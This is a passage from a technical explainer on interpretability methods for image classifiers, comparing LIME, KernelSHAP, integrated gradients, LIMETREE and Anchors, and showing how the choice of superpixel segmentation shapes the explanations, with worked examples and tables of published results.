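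LIME's regression can produce Shapley values with different weights, as Lundberg and Lee showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Their method, KernelSHAP, weights a mask that shows k of d segments by (d − 1)/(C(d, k) × k × (d − k)), where C(d, k) is the number of masks that show exactly k. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = d, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier on the fully hidden image and on the original. According to *Explaining by Removing*, scores from such a regression are guaranteed to add up to the difference between these two outputs only if both weights are infinite. The other weights are larger for images that are nearly complete or nearly empty. With 60 segments, the 60 masks that hide a single segment have about 15 times the combined weight of all the masks that hide exactly half. Apart from the weights, the regression is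 very close to LIME's, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) note in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*.

LIME's scores and Shapley values average the same changes in output, and *Stochastic Amortization* describes the weighting as the only difference between them. Neither is the correct one in general. Shapley values suit a user who wants to divide up the whole difference in output between the photograph and its hidden version. LIME's scores do not divide up any fixed amount, so it makes little sense to read them as percentages of the prediction.

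### Integrated gradients, added up over segments

Real networks are neither linear nor simple shape detectors, so Garreau and Mardaoui asked whether applying the linear formula to a linear approximation of a network would give roughly LIME's scores.

The obvious approximation uses the gradient at the original photograph, but it works badly for two reasons. The output can rise and fall on the way from the photograph to its replacement, and the gradient can be almost zero when the network is very confident. Garreau and Mardaoui instead average the gradient over the images on a straight line from the photograph to the version with every segment hidden. Calling this average gᵤ for pixel u, the linear formula becomes

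wⱼ ≈ Σ gᵤ(xᵤ − rᵤ), over the pixels in segment j

The approximation is a sum of integrated gradients over each segment. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients as an explanation method in 2017.

Garreau and Mardaoui tested it on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten categories, and 1,000 larger photographs from the 2017 ImageNet recognition challenge. For each image, they listed the segments with the highest positive scores under each method and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of segments on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

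| Network | Images | Layers | Accuracy | Overlap of top five | Overlap of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like, one block | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG-like, two blocks | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| VGG-like, three blocks | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet challenge | 88 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
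| DenseNet121 | ImageNet challenge | 121 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet challenge | 159 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Two random sets of five segments out of 60 would overlap by about 0.05, so even InceptionV3 is well above chance. But an overlap of 0.35 still means only two or three of the five segments agree. Garreau and Mardaoui found that when the lists differed, the segments were usually close together in the picture, but their scores were quite different.

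They attribute the decline to the growing complexity of the networks. The results for the four CIFAR-10 networks support this, because the overlap falls with depth while the images stay the same. The further drop to the large networks is harder to interpret, because the images change as well. Small images may also have fewer segments, which would raise the overlap expected by chance.

For a smooth network, the approximation takes much less computation, with 20 gradient computations instead of 1,000 queries. But it needs gradients, which a user with black-box access doesn't have. It also fails for classifiers whose output changes only in jumps, such as the shape detector or a random forest. A random forest's output is constant within each region of inputs and jumps only at the boundaries. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundaries, where it doesn't exist, so every integrated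 gradient is zero. LIME can still find large scores because it compares outputs on different sides of the jumps.

### How local is LIME?

The straight line from the photograph to its fully hidden version extends far from the original, although LIME is meant to explain the classifier close to one image. LIME's samples are also far from the original, because its coin flips hide about half the segments in almost every image, giving each a weight of about 0.5. The photographs in Garreau and Mardaoui's ImageNet test had about 60 segments on average.

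The number of masks that hide at most six segments is

C(60, 0) + C(60, 1) + … + C(60, 6) = 56,049,058

If all 2⁶⁰ masks of a 60-segment image are equally likely, a random mask has about a 5 in 10¹¹ chance of leaving at least nine tenths of the segments intact. LIME would need about 20 billion queries, not counting the original image, to expect one such image.

A smaller kernel width doesn't solve this, because it lowers the weight of distant images without changing which images LIME draws. With ν = 0.05 instead of the default 0.25, an image with half its segments hidden has a weight of about 0.00000004. The original image then outweighs all the others combined, and the ridge penalty, which hardly matters at the default width, pulls the scores towards zero. To be more local, LIME has to draw different masks, as later variants such as GLIME do.

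The choice of width can even reverse the meaning of a score by changing its sign. A plot in Garreau and Mardaoui's 2022 talk shows the score of one segment of an ImageNet photograph under InceptionV3 at widths from 0 to 1, with ten runs at each width. The score changes sign within that range but is small throughout, so the example casts doubt on scores near zero more than on the top five.

With all 2ᵈ masks and a very narrow kernel, LIME's scores would measure a different, truly local quantity. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* argues that they would approach leave-one-out values, where each value is the drop in output when a single segment is removed from the original photograph. The paper supports this with computations but does not prove it. For the beagle, the leave-one-out values are 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for the head, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for the body and 0 for the grass.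 Under the default weights, the head and body score 0.58 and 0.48, between these values and their Banzhaf values of 0.45 and 0.35.

Leave-one-out values take only d + 1 queries, but they miss anything that the picture contains twice. If a photograph shows two beagles and either one is enough for the label, hiding one changes nothing, so both get zero. Averaging over half-covered images avoids this because the second dog is often hidden too. This is a reason to sample images far from the original, as LIME does, though the resulting scores don't describe the effects of small changes to the photograph.

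### What a weighted sum cannot express

The two beagles also show that LIME's average can be the same for classifiers that behave differently. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise. The mean output is 1 with the first dog shown and 1/2 with it hidden, so each dog scores 0.5. If the classifier instead outputs 1 only when both dogs are visible, it is the shape detector with p = 2, and each dog again scores 0.5. Yet hiding only one dog has no effect in the first case and removes the label in the second.

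The surrogates for these two classifiers differ only in their intercepts. The intercept is 0.25 when either dog is enough and −0.25 when both are necessary. For the original photograph, the surrogate therefore predicts 1.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, although both classifiers output 1. R² is 0.67 for both, which shows that the surrogate is incomplete but not what it leaves out. If the output is 1 only when exactly one of the two dogs is visible, both scores are 0 and so is R².

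LIME fails differently on the sepia photograph that a model labels "retro", because segments cannot describe the tint. By default, LIME also replaces each hidden segment with its mean colour, which is still brownish, so every perturbed image remains sepia and all the scores should be close to zero. A more flexible surrogate model could represent the two dogs correctly, but not the tint.

### A tree instead of a sum

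In *LIMETREE*, Sokol and Flach (2025) replace the weighted sum with a regression tree. Each branching point in the tree tests whether one segment is visible, and each endpoint, or leaf, holds a prediction. A tree for the beagle could test for the head first and then the body. Its four leaves would hold 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, which reproduces all eight rows of the table exactly without testing for the grass. A tree can also represent the five-segment detector with a chain of five tests.

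The tree also predicts several classes at once, whereas LIME fits a separate surrogate for each. Sokol and Flach use a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, to which a network assigned probabilities of 99.28% for "tennis ball", 0.67% for "golden retriever" and 0.04% for "Labrador retriever". LIME gives the segment with the ball a large positive score for the first label and large negative scores for the two breeds. The three lists of scores do not clearly show how the network separates the breeds. The tree first splits on whether the ball is visible. If it is not, the breeds are almost equally likely, and the tree then splits on whether the dog's face is visible. "Golden retriever" comes out slightly ahead if it is, and "Labrador retriever" if it is not.

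Sokol and Flach prove that a tree can match the classifier exactly on every perturbed image. A tree with d levels can have 2ᵈ leaves, one for each mask of d segments, and each leaf can store the classifier's output for its mask. Building this complete table takes 1,024 queries for 10 segments, about a million for 20 and more than 10¹⁸ for 60, so the guarantee is only practical for a coarse segmentation.

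They offer a weaker guarantee for smaller trees. For each leaf, their algorithm finds the mask that reaches it with the fewest hidden segments, runs the classifier on that masked image and stores the output in the leaf. The tree then matches the classifier exactly on that image but may be wrong on others that reach the same leaf. In their experiments, this correction made trees less accurate overall than uncorrected trees of the same depth.

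Those experiments used pretrained networks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, replaced hidden segments with black, and used every possible mask instead of a sample. Sokol and Flach report that the uncorrected trees were more faithful than LIME at two thirds of its complexity, and the corrected ones at three quarters. This comparison favours the trees because it measures a tree's complexity by its depth as a share of the number of segments, and LIME's by the share of segments with a non-zero score. For 12 segments, a tree at two thirds of full complexity has eight levels and up to 256 leaves, while LIME has 12 scores and an intercept. A model with so many more numbers is very likely to fit better, particularly on the masks it was fitted to.

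Sokol and Flach tested whether people can use such a tree in a pilot study with eight participants, six of whom had a background in machine learning. The participants saw a picture with three segments, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, along with either six LIME explanations or one tree covering the same six labels. They then answered questions about how the presence of one object affected the network's confidence in another. They answered 25% more of the questions correctly with the tree, but all of them rated LIME as easy or very easy to use and the tree as difficult or very difficult.

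Sokol and Flach suspect that the participants misread LIME's explanations and were overconfident. Eight people are too few to establish this, and a tree built on three segments is unusually small. The questions were also about relations between objects, which a tree shows directly and a list of scores does not.

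## How does Anchors find a set of segments that is enough for the prediction?

Anchors searches only for the smallest set of segments that is enough to keep the label, whereas Sokol and Flach's trees are meant to reproduce the classifier's output on every perturbed image.

### Precision and coverage

Ribeiro and colleagues write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives image x, whereas in the LIME formulas f was the probability of one class. Let S be a set of segments from x, and let z be a perturbed image. Two numbers describe S:

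- prec(S), the precision, is the probability that f(z) = f(x) when z shows every segment in S and chance decides which others it shows.
- cov(S), the coverage, is the probability that a random z shows every segment in S.

S is an anchor if prec(S) is at least τ, a threshold that the user sets. With five segments fixed in a picture of 60, computing the precision exactly would take 2⁵⁵ queries, or about 36 quadrillion. The method therefore estimates it from a sample and asks for

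P(prec(S) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The true precision of S is a fixed number, so the probability refers to the random sampling used to estimate it. With δ = 0.05, at most one sample in 20 should lead the method to accept a set whose true precision is below τ. Among the sets that meet the condition, the method prefers the one with the greatest coverage.

For images, coverage turns out to be very simple. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_image module*, part of an open-source explanation library called Alibi, hides each segment with a probability of 1/2 by default. A random perturbed image then shows all the segments in S with probability

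cov(S) = 2^(−|S|)

where |S| is the number of segments in S. One segment has a coverage of 1/2, two have 1/4 and five have about 3%. The size of a segment in pixels doesn't matter, and neither does its place in the picture. Preferring the greatest coverage therefore means preferring the fewest segments.

Coverage is more informative for text than for images, where it depends only on the number of segments in the anchor. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) defines the coverage of a text anchor as the share of documents in a collection that contain the anchor's words. In its example, the anchor "great, not, bad, fine" for a restaurant review has a coverage of 0.12, meaning that 12% of the reviews contain all four words.

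### The beagle's anchor

The table of eight masks for the invented beagle classifier gives the exact precision of every set of segments. The head is visible in four rows, and two of them have the label "beagle".

| Segments held visible | Rows labelled "beagle" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 of 8 | 1/4 | 1 |
| head | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| body | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| grass | 1 of 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
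| head and body | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| head and grass | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| body and grass | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1/8 |

Only two sets reach a threshold of 0.95, and the anchor is the pair of head and body because it has the greater coverage. The whole picture always reaches the threshold, since a copy with nothing hidden is the original. Every image therefore has at least one anchor, though it may not be useful.

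The probabilities affect the anchor only by determining the label. If the cut-off for "beagle" were a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the head alone would have a precision of 1, and the anchor would shrink to one segment. LIME's scores for "beagle" would stay the same, because LIME fits the probabilities and doesn't use the cut-off.

### Growing a set one segment at a time

A picture with 60 segments has 2⁶⁰ possible sets, too many to test, so the search builds a set one segment at a time. It starts with the empty set, which applies to every perturbed image. In the first round, it compares the 60 single segments and keeps the most precise one. It then pairs that segment with each of the remaining 59, keeps the most precise pair, and continues adding segments this way until a set passes the test for an anchor.

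In each round, Anchors has to compare the unknown precisions of dozens of candidate sets. Testing them all equally often would waste most of the queries on poor candidates, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the comparison as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of winning. Each candidate set is a machine, or arm. Pulling it means drawing a perturbed image that shows the candidate's segments and running the classifier on it, and the pull counts as a win if the label stays the same. Because the goal is only to identify the best arm, a losing pull has no penalty beyond the query it uses.

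Anchors chooses which candidates to sample using KL-LUCB, an algorithm from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. KL-LUCB keeps lower and upper confidence bounds on every candidate's precision. At each step, it takes the candidate with the highest observed precision and the rival with the highest upper bound, and draws one more perturbed image for each. It stops when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. The chosen candidate's precision is then within ε of the best one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared this kind of targeted sampling with "racing" strategies and found strong evidence in favour of targeted sampling.

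Seldon's search code also reuses earlier queries. If an image drawn for the empty set shows the beagle's head, it also counts as a test of the head. This is valid because a coin flip still decides whether each other segment is shown, just as in a test of the head alone.

### One confidence bound worked out

Suppose a candidate keeps the label in 97 of 100 perturbed images. The observed share p is 0.97, but the true precision q could be lower. KL-LUCB measures how poorly a value of q fits the observation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in its name:

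kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The lower bound is the smallest q for which n × kl(p, q) is at most β, where n is the number of images and β is the exploration level. A simple choice for β is log(1/0.05), or about 3.00.

For 97 matches in 100, q = 0.91 gives 100 × 0.0290 = 2.90, which is just inside the limit, and q = 0.90 gives 3.65, which is outside, so the lower bound is about 0.91. The upper bound is above 0.99. Since 0.95 lies between the two bounds, these 100 images are not enough to certify a precision of 0.95 or rule it out, and the search has to draw more.

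For 970 matches in 1,000, q = 0.955 gives 1,000 × 0.00295 = 2.95, and q = 0.95 gives 4.88. The lower bound is about 0.955, so the candidate passes. The observed share is the same in both cases.

A simpler bound subtracts √(β/2n) from the observed share, whatever that share is. For 970 in 1,000, it gives 0.97 − 0.039 = 0.931, which would not be enough. The KL bound is tighter because a yes-or-no outcome varies little when its probability is close to 1, as a good anchor's precision is.

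A search that tests many candidates needs a level higher than 3.00, because each test is another chance of a lucky sample. To decide whether a kept candidate is an anchor, Seldon's code sets the level to log((1 + (w − 1)d)/δ), where w is the number of candidates kept per round and d is the number of segments. With w = 10, d = 60 and δ = 0.05, the level is about 9.3. The lower bound for 970 in 1,000 then drops to 0.941, so the same candidate fails.

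The algorithm uses an even higher level to rank candidates against each other. For K candidates at step t, the level is log(405.5 × K × t^1.1/δ) plus the logarithm of that result, or about 15.7 for 60 candidates at the first step. The level grows with t because the algorithm rechecks its bounds after every draw, and a bound that holds with 95% confidence at any one check holds with less confidence across all of them.

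### Why keep ten candidates instead of one

A search that keeps only one candidate per round cannot undo an early choice. Suppose a picture has seven segments and keeps its label exactly when segments 2 and 3 are both visible, or when segment 1 is visible along with at least two of segments 4 to 7. The smallest anchor is {2, 3}, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4.

Segment 1 alone has a precision of 0.77, segments 2 and 3 each have 0.67, and each of the others has 0.58. A search that keeps only one candidate therefore keeps segment 1. In the next round, its best pair is {1, 4} or one of three equivalent pairs, with a precision of 0.91. This is below 0.95, so the search adds a third segment, such as 5, and stops with {1, 4, 5}. This set is a true anchor with a precision of 1, but its coverage is only 1/8, and the user never learns about the pair {2, 3}.

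Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps several candidates per round and extends all of them. In the example, keeping two is enough, because the search keeps segment 2 or 3 in the first round and adds the other in the second. For a picture with 60 segments, keeping ten leaves 545 of the 1,770 possible pairs as candidates in the second round. KL-LUCB now compares the weakest of the ten kept candidates with the strongest excluded one.

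The search also discards any candidate whose coverage is no greater than that of the best anchor so far, since adding segments can only reduce coverage. With coin-flip masks, each added segment halves coverage, so once the search finds an anchor, it discards all larger sets and ends. If several anchors of the same size pass in the same round, their true coverages are equal. Seldon's code estimates coverage from 10,000 random masks and picks the anchor with the highest estimate, so the choice among them is effectively random.

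### Settings in the paper and in Seldon's library

Ribeiro and colleagues chose settings they called "reasonable values" and left studying the effect of changing them to future work. Nearly all of Seldon's default settings for images are different.

| | Ribeiro and colleagues | Seldon, image defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold τ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| δ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Tolerance ε in ranking candidates | 0.1 | 0.15 |
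| Candidates kept per round (beam width) | 10 | 1 |
| Segmentation | quickshift | SLIC |
| Replacement | another picture | the segment's mean colour |
| Condition for accepting a set | lower bound above τ | observed share at least τ, lower bound above τ − 0.05 |

The names can cause confusion, because Seldon calls the precision threshold "threshold" and uses "tau" for the tolerance that the paper calls ε.

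With its default beam width of 1, the library runs the one-candidate search that misses the pair {2, 3}. Its acceptance condition is also looser than the paper's. With δ = 0.1, a set with 97 matches in 100 images has a lower bound of about 0.92, which is above 0.90, so the library accepts it. Under the paper's condition, the set would need many more images.

### Segments that do not belong

A set that passes the test is enough for the label, but it may contain segments that the label doesn't need. This can happen with the five-segment shape detector from the previous section, which fires only if all five segments are visible. The smallest anchor therefore consists of those five. In the first round, a segment on the shape has a precision of 1/16 and any other segment has 1/32. The difference of 0.03 is within the tolerance of 0.1, so KL-LUCB can choose either and still meet its guarantee.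 The difference grows to 0.06 once the set contains one segment of the shape, and to 0.125, above the tolerance, once it contains two. Until then, the search may add irrelevant segments, and it has no step that removes them later.

Lopardo and colleagues prove that an idealised version of Anchors, which knows every precision exactly and compares every possible set, never includes a word in its anchor if the classifier ignores that word. They also show that this property fails when Anchors estimates precision from a sample, and that the standard implementation of Anchors for text violates it.

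Seldon's code can also return a segment when none is necessary. It first tests the empty set on 100 perturbed images. If the lower bound on precision is above 0.95, it returns an empty anchor, meaning that the label holds whichever segments the coin flips hide. With the default settings, this requires at least 99 of the 100 images to match the original label. If 97 match, the code moves on to single segments without drawing more images to test the empty set. A one-segment anchor is therefore weak evidence that the segment affects the prediction. Comparing the anchor's precision with that of the empty set would show how much the segment adds.

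### "Both dogs" and "either dog"

In the photograph with two beagles, Anchors can show whether the classifier needs both dogs or only one of them. LIME with equal weights cannot, because it gives each dog a score of 0.5 in both cases.

If the classifier needs both dogs to be visible, keeping only the first dog fixed as visible gives a precision of 1/2, because the second is visible half the time. Only the pair reaches 0.95, so the pair is the anchor. If either dog is enough, each dog alone has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2. The empty set has a precision of 3/4, which is too low, so Anchors returns one of the two dogs, and which one it returns depends on chance.

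A reader who sees one dog outlined learns that it is enough for the prediction, but not that the other dog would also have been enough. They may conclude that the classifier ignored the second dog. To check whether the outlined dog is necessary, they can hide it and run the classifier again.

Sufficiency also fails to distinguish some rules. For example, the classifier that outputs "yes" only when exactly one dog is visible labels the original photograph "no", because both dogs are visible. Both have to stay visible to guarantee "no", so the anchor is the pair, the same as for the classifier that outputs "yes" only when both dogs are visible.

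### The beagle photograph

Ribeiro and colleagues took the anchor for their real beagle as evidence that the Inception network relies on the parts of the dog in the anchor to identify the breed. They concluded from the composites that still scored above 90% for "beagle" that legs, dry land and the absence of a human body are less essential to the network than a person would expect.

The composites support that conclusion in a limited sense. In each one, the network made the prediction without legs, for example, while the anchor was in place. Legs could still matter when the face is hidden. The composites were also selected for their high probability, so they do not show how the network behaves on typical ones. Ribeiro and colleagues do not report this anchor's precision or number of segments.

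### Long anchors and interchangeable anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a prediction close to the classifier's decision boundary, or one for a very rare class, may need a long anchor. In their example, a model gives a probability of 0.57 that the person in a census record earns more than $50,000. The anchor lists nine of the record's twelve attributes and shows little except that almost any change would flip the prediction. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such a case, as long as readers do not apply it to other records.

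Anchors can grow quickly as a classifier requires more visible segments. In an invented example, an image has 20 segments that count equally, and the classifier keeps its label if at least nine are visible. With three segments fixed as visible, at least six of the other 17 must also be visible, which has a probability of 0.93. With four fixed, the probability of keeping the label is 0.96, so four segments make an anchor. If the classifier instead requires 15 visible segments, the anchor needs 14. LIME would give all 20 segments the same score in both cases.

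Any four of the 20 segments are enough in the first case, so there are 4,845 equally good anchors. A user who sees one of them has no reason to think its four segments are special.

Lopardo and colleagues found the same effect in text. They studied linear classifiers, which add up a weight for every word and return a positive label if the total exceeds zero. Their result applies equally to an image classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the mask's entries, because such a sum treats each segment like a word that occurs once. If segment j has weight wⱼ and the constant term is b, the precision of a set S is approximately

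Φ( (b + ΣS w + ½ Σrest w) / (½ √(Σrest w²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, ΣS adds over the segments in S and Σrest over all the others. The numerator is the average total when S is visible and coin flips decide the rest, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that total. The approximation improves as the number of segments grows.

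For a linear classifier, under mild conditions, the idealised version of Anchors picks the segments with the largest positive weights and stops as soon as the precision is high enough. LIME's scores for such a classifier are the same weights, so the two methods agree, except that Anchors leaves out the segments below its stopping point in the ranking.

Lopardo and colleagues checked this on text by training logistic models on three sets of reviews and running the standard Anchors code. They used the Jaccard index to compare each anchor with the same number of highest-weighted words.

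| Reviews | All positive documents | Documents with a probability below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The match is good for uncertain predictions and poor overall. Lopardo and colleagues explain that when a classifier is very confident, many anchors pass the test and the code picks one at random. They left images to future work, but this should worry users of image anchors too, because people tend to demonstrate explanations on photographs that a network classifies with confidence.

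They ran the same comparison on neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, replacing the weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word. The overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 over all positive documents and was mostly higher for uncertain ones. Garreau and Mardaoui similarly found that gradients can approximate LIME's scores, although the networks here were simple and ignored word order.

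Another of their results is that Anchors can leave out a word the classifier needs if the text repeats it. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If each word occurs once, the anchor contains both. If "very" occurs five times, at least one copy remains after the coin flips with a probability of 31/32, or about 0.97, so Anchors reports only "good". With four copies the probability is 0.94, which is too low, and "very" stays in the anchor. The same can happen with images. If a photograph shows five beagles and any one of them is enough for the label, the empty set has a precision of 0.97, so the correct anchor contains none of the dogs.

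Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that anchors from two different inputs may both apply to a new input and predict different labels. They consider this unlikely and suggest raising the precision threshold if it happens. It can hardly happen with images, because each segment belongs to one photograph.

### What the guarantee covers

An anchor's precision is measured on the perturbed images that the method draws, so changing how it draws them changes the precision, even with the same classifier and photograph. In the picture where either dog is enough for the prediction, hiding each segment with a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5 raises the precision of the empty set from 0.75 to 0.96, and the anchor goes from one dog to no segments. Changing what replaces the hidden segments can also change the precision, because a dog filled with its own mean colour and a dog covered by a street scene are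 different inputs.

Even among the images that the method draws, a precision of 0.95 allows exceptions. An anchor of five segments in a picture of 60 applies to 36 quadrillion masks, and up to 1.8 quadrillion of them may change the label. These exceptions may be concentrated in certain combinations, for example if one segment flips the label every time it appears with a certain few others.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) tested anchors against a stricter standard. It used five tabular datasets and boosted trees, a type of model that a program can analyse exhaustively. It calls an explanation "optimistic" if at least one possible input fits the explanation but gets a different label.

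| Dataset | Optimistic LIME explanations | Optimistic anchors |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| lending | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| compas | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| german | 85.3% | 99.7% |

Anchors did worse than LIME on four of the five datasets. But a single counterexample is enough to make an anchor optimistic, and a 95% target allows for some counterexamples. The table therefore shows that the rest of the input can sometimes change the prediction, but not that the anchors missed their target.

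In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, from the same year, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues tested more directly whether an anchor is enough for the prediction. They trained small neural networks on the adult, lending and recidivism data, using only weights of −1 and 1 so that each network could be written as a logical formula. A counting program then estimated what share of the inputs that fit an anchor get the predicted label, first among all possible inputs and then among those near the original record. The anchors were fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others.

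Part of that gap probably arises because the two methods weight inputs differently. For tables, Anchors fills in the free attributes from real records, so common combinations come up often. The count over all possible inputs gives every combination the same weight, however rare. An anchor can therefore reach the required precision on inputs sampled by Anchors but fall short of it over all possible inputs.

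*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) checked explanations from LIME, SHAP (the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP) and Anchors. Few were correct when every combination of attributes counted. A much larger share were correct once background knowledge excluded combinations that cannot occur, though most of the correct explanations still contained more attributes than they needed.

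Narodytska and colleagues point out that their method requires a logical description of all valid inputs, which may not exist for images. Someone with an image anchor can run a more modest check by keeping the anchor visible, drawing random masks that weren't used in the search, and counting how often the label stays the same. The resulting precision will tend to be somewhat lower than the reported one, because the search selects an anchor partly for a high precision estimate that may be due to chance. Repeating the check with a different replacement for the hidden segments would show whether the anchor depends on what covers them.

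## How are the segments drawn, and how much does the choice matter?

The LIME package defaults to quickshift, and Seldon's version of Anchors defaults to SLIC. Comparisons of segmentation methods often also include Felzenszwalb's graph method and compact watershed. All four methods group pixels that are close together and look alike, without recognising objects.

### Four ways to divide a picture

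Vedaldi and Soatto (2008) introduced quickshift in *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking*. For a colour picture, each pixel becomes a point with five coordinates, two for its position and three for its colour. Quickshift first estimates the density of points around each pixel. Every pixel adds exp(−distance²/2σ²) to this density, so neighbours of a similar colour add a lot and all others add almost nothing. The algorithm then links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density. These links join all the pixels into one tree, and cutting every link longer than a threshold splits the tree into segments.

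A row of eight grey pixels shows the steps. The first three are dark and the last five are light, and the difference in brightness counts as much as a distance of five pixels. With σ = 1, the densities are 1.74, 2.21 and 1.74 for the dark pixels and 1.75, 2.36, 2.48, 2.36 and 1.75 for the light ones. Six pixels link to a neighbour at a distance of 1. The second pixel is the densest dark one, so it has to link across the edge to the fifth, at a distance of √(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8. The sixth pixel has the highest density and links to nothing. A threshold of 3 cuts only the long link and leaves two segments, one dark and one light. A threshold of 10 leaves one segment.

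According to the documentation of VLFeat, an open-source vision library, the kernel size σ sets the size of the neighbourhood used to estimate the density. A larger kernel smooths away small peaks and usually gives fewer, larger segments. Raising the distance threshold also gives fewer segments. A third setting, the ratio, balances colour against position. A single run yields the segmentation for every threshold, as Vedaldi and Soatto point out, but the user cannot choose the number of segments directly.

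With SLIC, short for Simple Linear Iterative Clustering, the user can. It runs k-means, a standard clustering method, in the same five-dimensional space. For a picture of N pixels and k requested segments, SLIC places k centres on a regular grid with a spacing of S = √(N/k). It moves each centre slightly, away from any edge, and assigns every pixel to the nearest centre in its vicinity. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats the assignment until the centres settle. Finally, it attaches stray pixels to a neighbouring segment. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, give the distance as

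D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² × m²)

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s the distance in the picture and m the compactness. One grid spacing therefore counts as much as a colour difference of m. Suppose a pixel lies half a spacing from centre A, with a colour difference of 12, and 0.9 spacings from centre B, with a colour difference of 3. With m = 10, the distances are 13.0 and 9.5, and the pixel joins B, which it resembles. With m = 20, they are 15.6 and 18.2, and it joins A, which is nearer. High compactness gives tidy, almost square segments, and low compactness gives segments that follow colour edges.

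Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's 2004 method treats the picture as a graph in which each pair of neighbouring pixels is joined by an edge weighted by their difference. Every pixel starts as its own segment. The algorithm goes through the edges from the smallest difference to the largest, and merges the two segments an edge connects if the difference is no greater than either segment's limit. A segment's limit is the largest difference it has already merged across, plus a "scale" setting divided by the segment's size. Small segments therefore merge easily, but large ones merge only across small differences. Raising the scale gives larger segments, but their number and size still vary greatly with local contrast.

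Compact watershed starts from a greyscale image in which edges are bright. It treats brightness as height and floods this landscape from starting points, called markers, until the pools meet at the ridges. Each pool becomes a segment. The number of markers largely determines the number of segments, and a compactness setting makes it harder for a pool to reach distant pixels.

scikit-image's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms* runs all four on a half-size copy of the astronaut photograph that Karakaya and Ercetin used.

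| Algorithm | Settings | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | kernel size 3, maximum distance 6, ratio 0.5 | 695 |
| SLIC | 250 centres, compactness 10 | 196 |
| Felzenszwalb | scale 100, minimum size 50 pixels | 194 |
| Compact watershed | 250 markers, compactness 0.001 | 256 |

These counts depend on the settings, so they can't be used to rank the algorithms. But switching algorithms without adjusting the settings may change the number of segments severalfold.

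### The segments are part of the explanation

The invented beagle classifier illustrates the effect of changing only the segment outlines. So far its picture has had three segments: the head, the body and the grass.

Suppose a coarser segmentation puts the whole dog in one segment. The probability is now 0.9 when the dog is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden. With equal weights, LIME gives the dog a score of 0.8, and the grass still gets 0. R² rises from 0.84 to 1 because the probability no longer depends on a combination of two segments, which a weighted sum can't fully capture. The anchor shrinks from two segments to one, and its coverage rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

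Another segmentation, also with two segments, might join the head to the grass behind it. The head-and-grass segment scores 0.45 and the body scores 0.35. A display of the result would outline the grass as evidence for "beagle", although the grass does not affect the classifier's output. The anchor would be the entire picture, so it would not locate the evidence.

| Segments | LIME scores | R² | Anchor | Coverage |
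|---|---|---|---|---|
| head; body; grass | 0.45; 0.35; 0 | 0.84 | head and body | 1/4 |
| dog; grass | 0.8; 0 | 1 | dog | 1/2 |
| head with grass; body | 0.45; 0.35 | 0.84 | whole picture | 1/4 |

All three explanations are correct for their own segments. R² and coverage are both highest for the version that keeps the whole dog in one segment, but that version can't show that the head matters more than the body.

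The segmentation also determines how many numbers LIME estimates, one score per segment plus an intercept. For the astronaut photograph, LIME estimates 197 numbers with the SLIC segments and 696 with the quickshift segments, using the default 1,000 queries in both cases.

The segmentation also affects what the picture shows when a segment is hidden. Hiding a segment that covers a whole wheel leaves a car without a wheel, but if the segment covers only an irregular fragment, the wheel looks damaged. A segment drawn closely around one colour may hardly change when LIME replaces its pixels with their mean colour.

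### Segments that match what a person would mark

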